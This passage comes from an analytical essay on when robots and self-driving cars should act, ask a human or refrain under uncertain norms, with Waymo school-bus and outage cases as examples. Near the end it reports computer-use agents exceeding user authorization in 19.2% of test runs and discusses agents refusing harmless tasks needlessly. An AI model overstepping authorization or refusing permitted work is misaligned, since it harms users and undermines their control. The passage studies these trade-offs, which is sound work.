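Suppose the nurse gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether or not the norm exists. Asking is then worth

(1 − p)(1 − e)B − pe(V − B) − c

At the lit door, a 5% rate of wrong answers lowers the value of asking from 0.4 to −0.14, so the robot should take the detour without asking. The break-even error rate is about 3.7%. If V were 10,000, the break-even rate would be about 0.04%, or one wrong answer in 2,500, and few people are that reliable. So when the harm is very serious, asking is better than acting, but refraining can be better than asking. In the kitchen, the same 5% error rate lowers the value of asking only from 0.4 to 0.335.

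The value of asking also depends on the direction of the errors. The cautious nurses from the earlier example wrongly say no 30% of the time but wrongly say yes only 1% of the time. Asking them about the lit door is worth 0.03, which is more than asking a nurse who is wrong 5% of the time in both directions, even though the cautious nurses make far more mistakes overall.

The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a real case in Austin, Texas, on January 12, 2026. State law requires drivers to stop, and stay stopped, for a school bus that has stopped with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. An empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for such a bus. It sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant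 answered no, and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Nobody was hit.

The car was right to stop and went wrong only because it asked. Waiting for a bus to load takes perhaps a minute, so even a perfect answer could have saved little time, while a wrong yes could have killed a child. With B so small and V so large, the car should have waited for the stop arms to fold.

Copying other drivers wouldn't have helped either. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, four of them before the Waymo moved. A learner that watched only that traffic would have seen plenty of cases where the norm applied but little evidence that it existed.

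### When refraining breaks a norm

The decision rule gives refraining a value of zero, which is wrong if a norm requires the act. If r is the probability that a norm does, and H is the harm of failing to comply, refraining is worth −rH. With r = 0.2 and H = 100, this is −20, so even an act worth −9 is better if there's no time to ask. A robot blocking an emergency team in a corridor faces roughly this choice.

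Software can also apply such a duty where none exists. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation of why its cars had been passing stopped school buses the previous autumn. The cars stopped or began to stop, as they should. But Waymo had also designed them not to get in the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. In some cases the software calculated that the car might be blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, so the car drove on.

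Both norms are sensible, and the cars had followed both before. The trouble began with an August 2025 software release that changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. Some cars then wrongly treated standing still as a violation. Waymo's fix was to rank staying stopped for a bus with its signals on above getting out of the way.

That didn't end the violations. In a letter to Waymo dated November 20, 2025, the city's school district counted 19 since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week (Austin ISD, 2025). Five came after Waymo had assured the district on November 5 that an update was in place, but they are weak evidence against the fix because Waymo was still installing it on some cars until November 17. Stronger evidence comes from an inquiry into 2,895 of the cars that the federal regulator opened in November 2026. Most of the incidents it is examining happened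 after Waymo had finished the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The January case suggests one reason, which is that ranking the norms correctly doesn't help if a remote assistant tells the car that the bus has no active signals.

The school district asked Waymo to stop driving in Austin during the hours around school, which would have prevented these violations but cut about eight hours of service a day. Caution has other drawbacks too. Bindley (2025) reports in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* that Waymo had made its cars "confidently assertive" because overly passive ones disrupted traffic. One Waymo manager gives the example of a delivery truck that stops in the lane. A driver mustn't cross the double yellow line, but mustn't obstruct traffic either, and Waymo's cars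 now go around the truck. A robot that treated every unclear act as forbidden would stay behind it and obstruct traffic.

Keeping the cars off freeways may also make some passengers less safe, if they make those trips in human-driven cars instead. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, but the size of the effect on freeways is uncertain because that figure covers all of Waymo's driving.

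### One policy in thousands of cars

The 11 closed-lane incidents took place over 40 days, which averages to one incident every 45 years for each of the 4,488 recalled vehicles. A person who misread a closure that rarely would be an excellent driver, but the fleet did it about twice a week. Waymo says its cars encounter one-in-a-million events every week.

Copies of the same software also make the same mistakes, so if one robot's guess about the kitchen is wrong, every copy's guess is wrong too. Over 1,000 trips through hospital kitchens, acting has an expected total of 500, from a 90% chance of gaining 1,000 and a 10% chance of losing 4,000. If each robot instead guessed independently about a different norm, they would almost never all be wrong together. The seven cars that drove between the cones on one day and the school bus problem that arrived with one software release are probably examples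 of shared errors.

On the other hand, copies can share an answer. If one question settles n occasions, then asking is worth n(1 − p)B − c in total, and it is better than acting when

n > c / (p(V − B))

For the kitchen with c at 0.5, asking becomes better than acting after two occasions. If the engineers spent 33 hours of staff time establishing the norm, c would be about 1,000, and the work would be better than acting after about 2,500 occasions. A fleet can therefore justify careful research into norms that a single robot should just guess at. This holds only if the answer applies to later occasions. "Trolleys may use the kitchen" does, but "this bus has no active signals" doesn't help with the next bus.

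When many cars each have to ask a question at the same time, asking causes longer delays. On December 20, 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, where Waymo had about 1,000 cars. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. So many asked for confirmation that a backlog formed, and the delays added to the congestion.

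Suppose a company's staff can answer 20 questions a minute. If its cars ask five a minute, each gets an answer almost at once. If a power cut raises this to 60, the queue grows by 40 a minute, and a car that joins it after ten minutes waits 20 minutes. For the hospital robot, a wait that long would raise c from 0.5 to 10, and asking about the lit door would be worth −9.1, slightly worse than driving straight in.

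Stopping was not a safe alternative because stalled cars blocked the streets. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warns that hundreds of stalled cars could block emergency crews in an earthquake or fire. According to a comment from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, which is hard to clear up if the company treats each car as independent. The harm done by one car stopping depended on how many others had stopped nearby.

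Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. After the power cut, it began giving the whole fleet information about regional outages, so that cars could cross dark intersections more decisively, with less need for each one to request confirmation.

### Counting both kinds of mistake

Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes over more than 270 million driverless miles, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse. An independent study of about 50 million miles found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Bryan Reimer, an MIT researcher whom Sataua interviewed, cautions that the software keeps changing, so many of those miles were driven by earlier versions.

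This record is strong evidence about ordinary driving but weak evidence about rarely triggered norms. The closed-lane incidents caused no collisions, so they don't affect the crash figures. As with the robot's test trips, measuring compliance requires counting triggers, which here are closures and stopped buses. If Waymos in Austin met 300 stopped school buses a week, 1.5 violations a week would be a rate of 0.5%. If they met 3,000, the rate would be 0.05%. Comparing that rate with the rate for human drivers would show whether the cars are worse than the people they replace, and Waymo's safety board looked at human figures before deciding on the 2025 recall.

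Tests of AI agents that work on computers often count only one of the two mistakes. In tests by Zhang, Li and colleagues, agents went beyond what the user had authorized in 19.2% of runs. An agent that refused every task would score a perfect 0% on that measure, so researchers should also report how often agents refuse needlessly.

The decision rule determines how many needless refusals are as bad as one violation. A violation loses V − B compared with refraining, while a needless refusal gives up B. Suppose a more cautious version of an agent oversteps on 100 tasks in every 1,000 instead of 192. If violations are as minor as in the kitchen, the added caution is worthwhile only if it adds fewer than 368 needless refusals. If they are as serious as at the lit door, it would be worthwhile even if the agent refused every harmless task.
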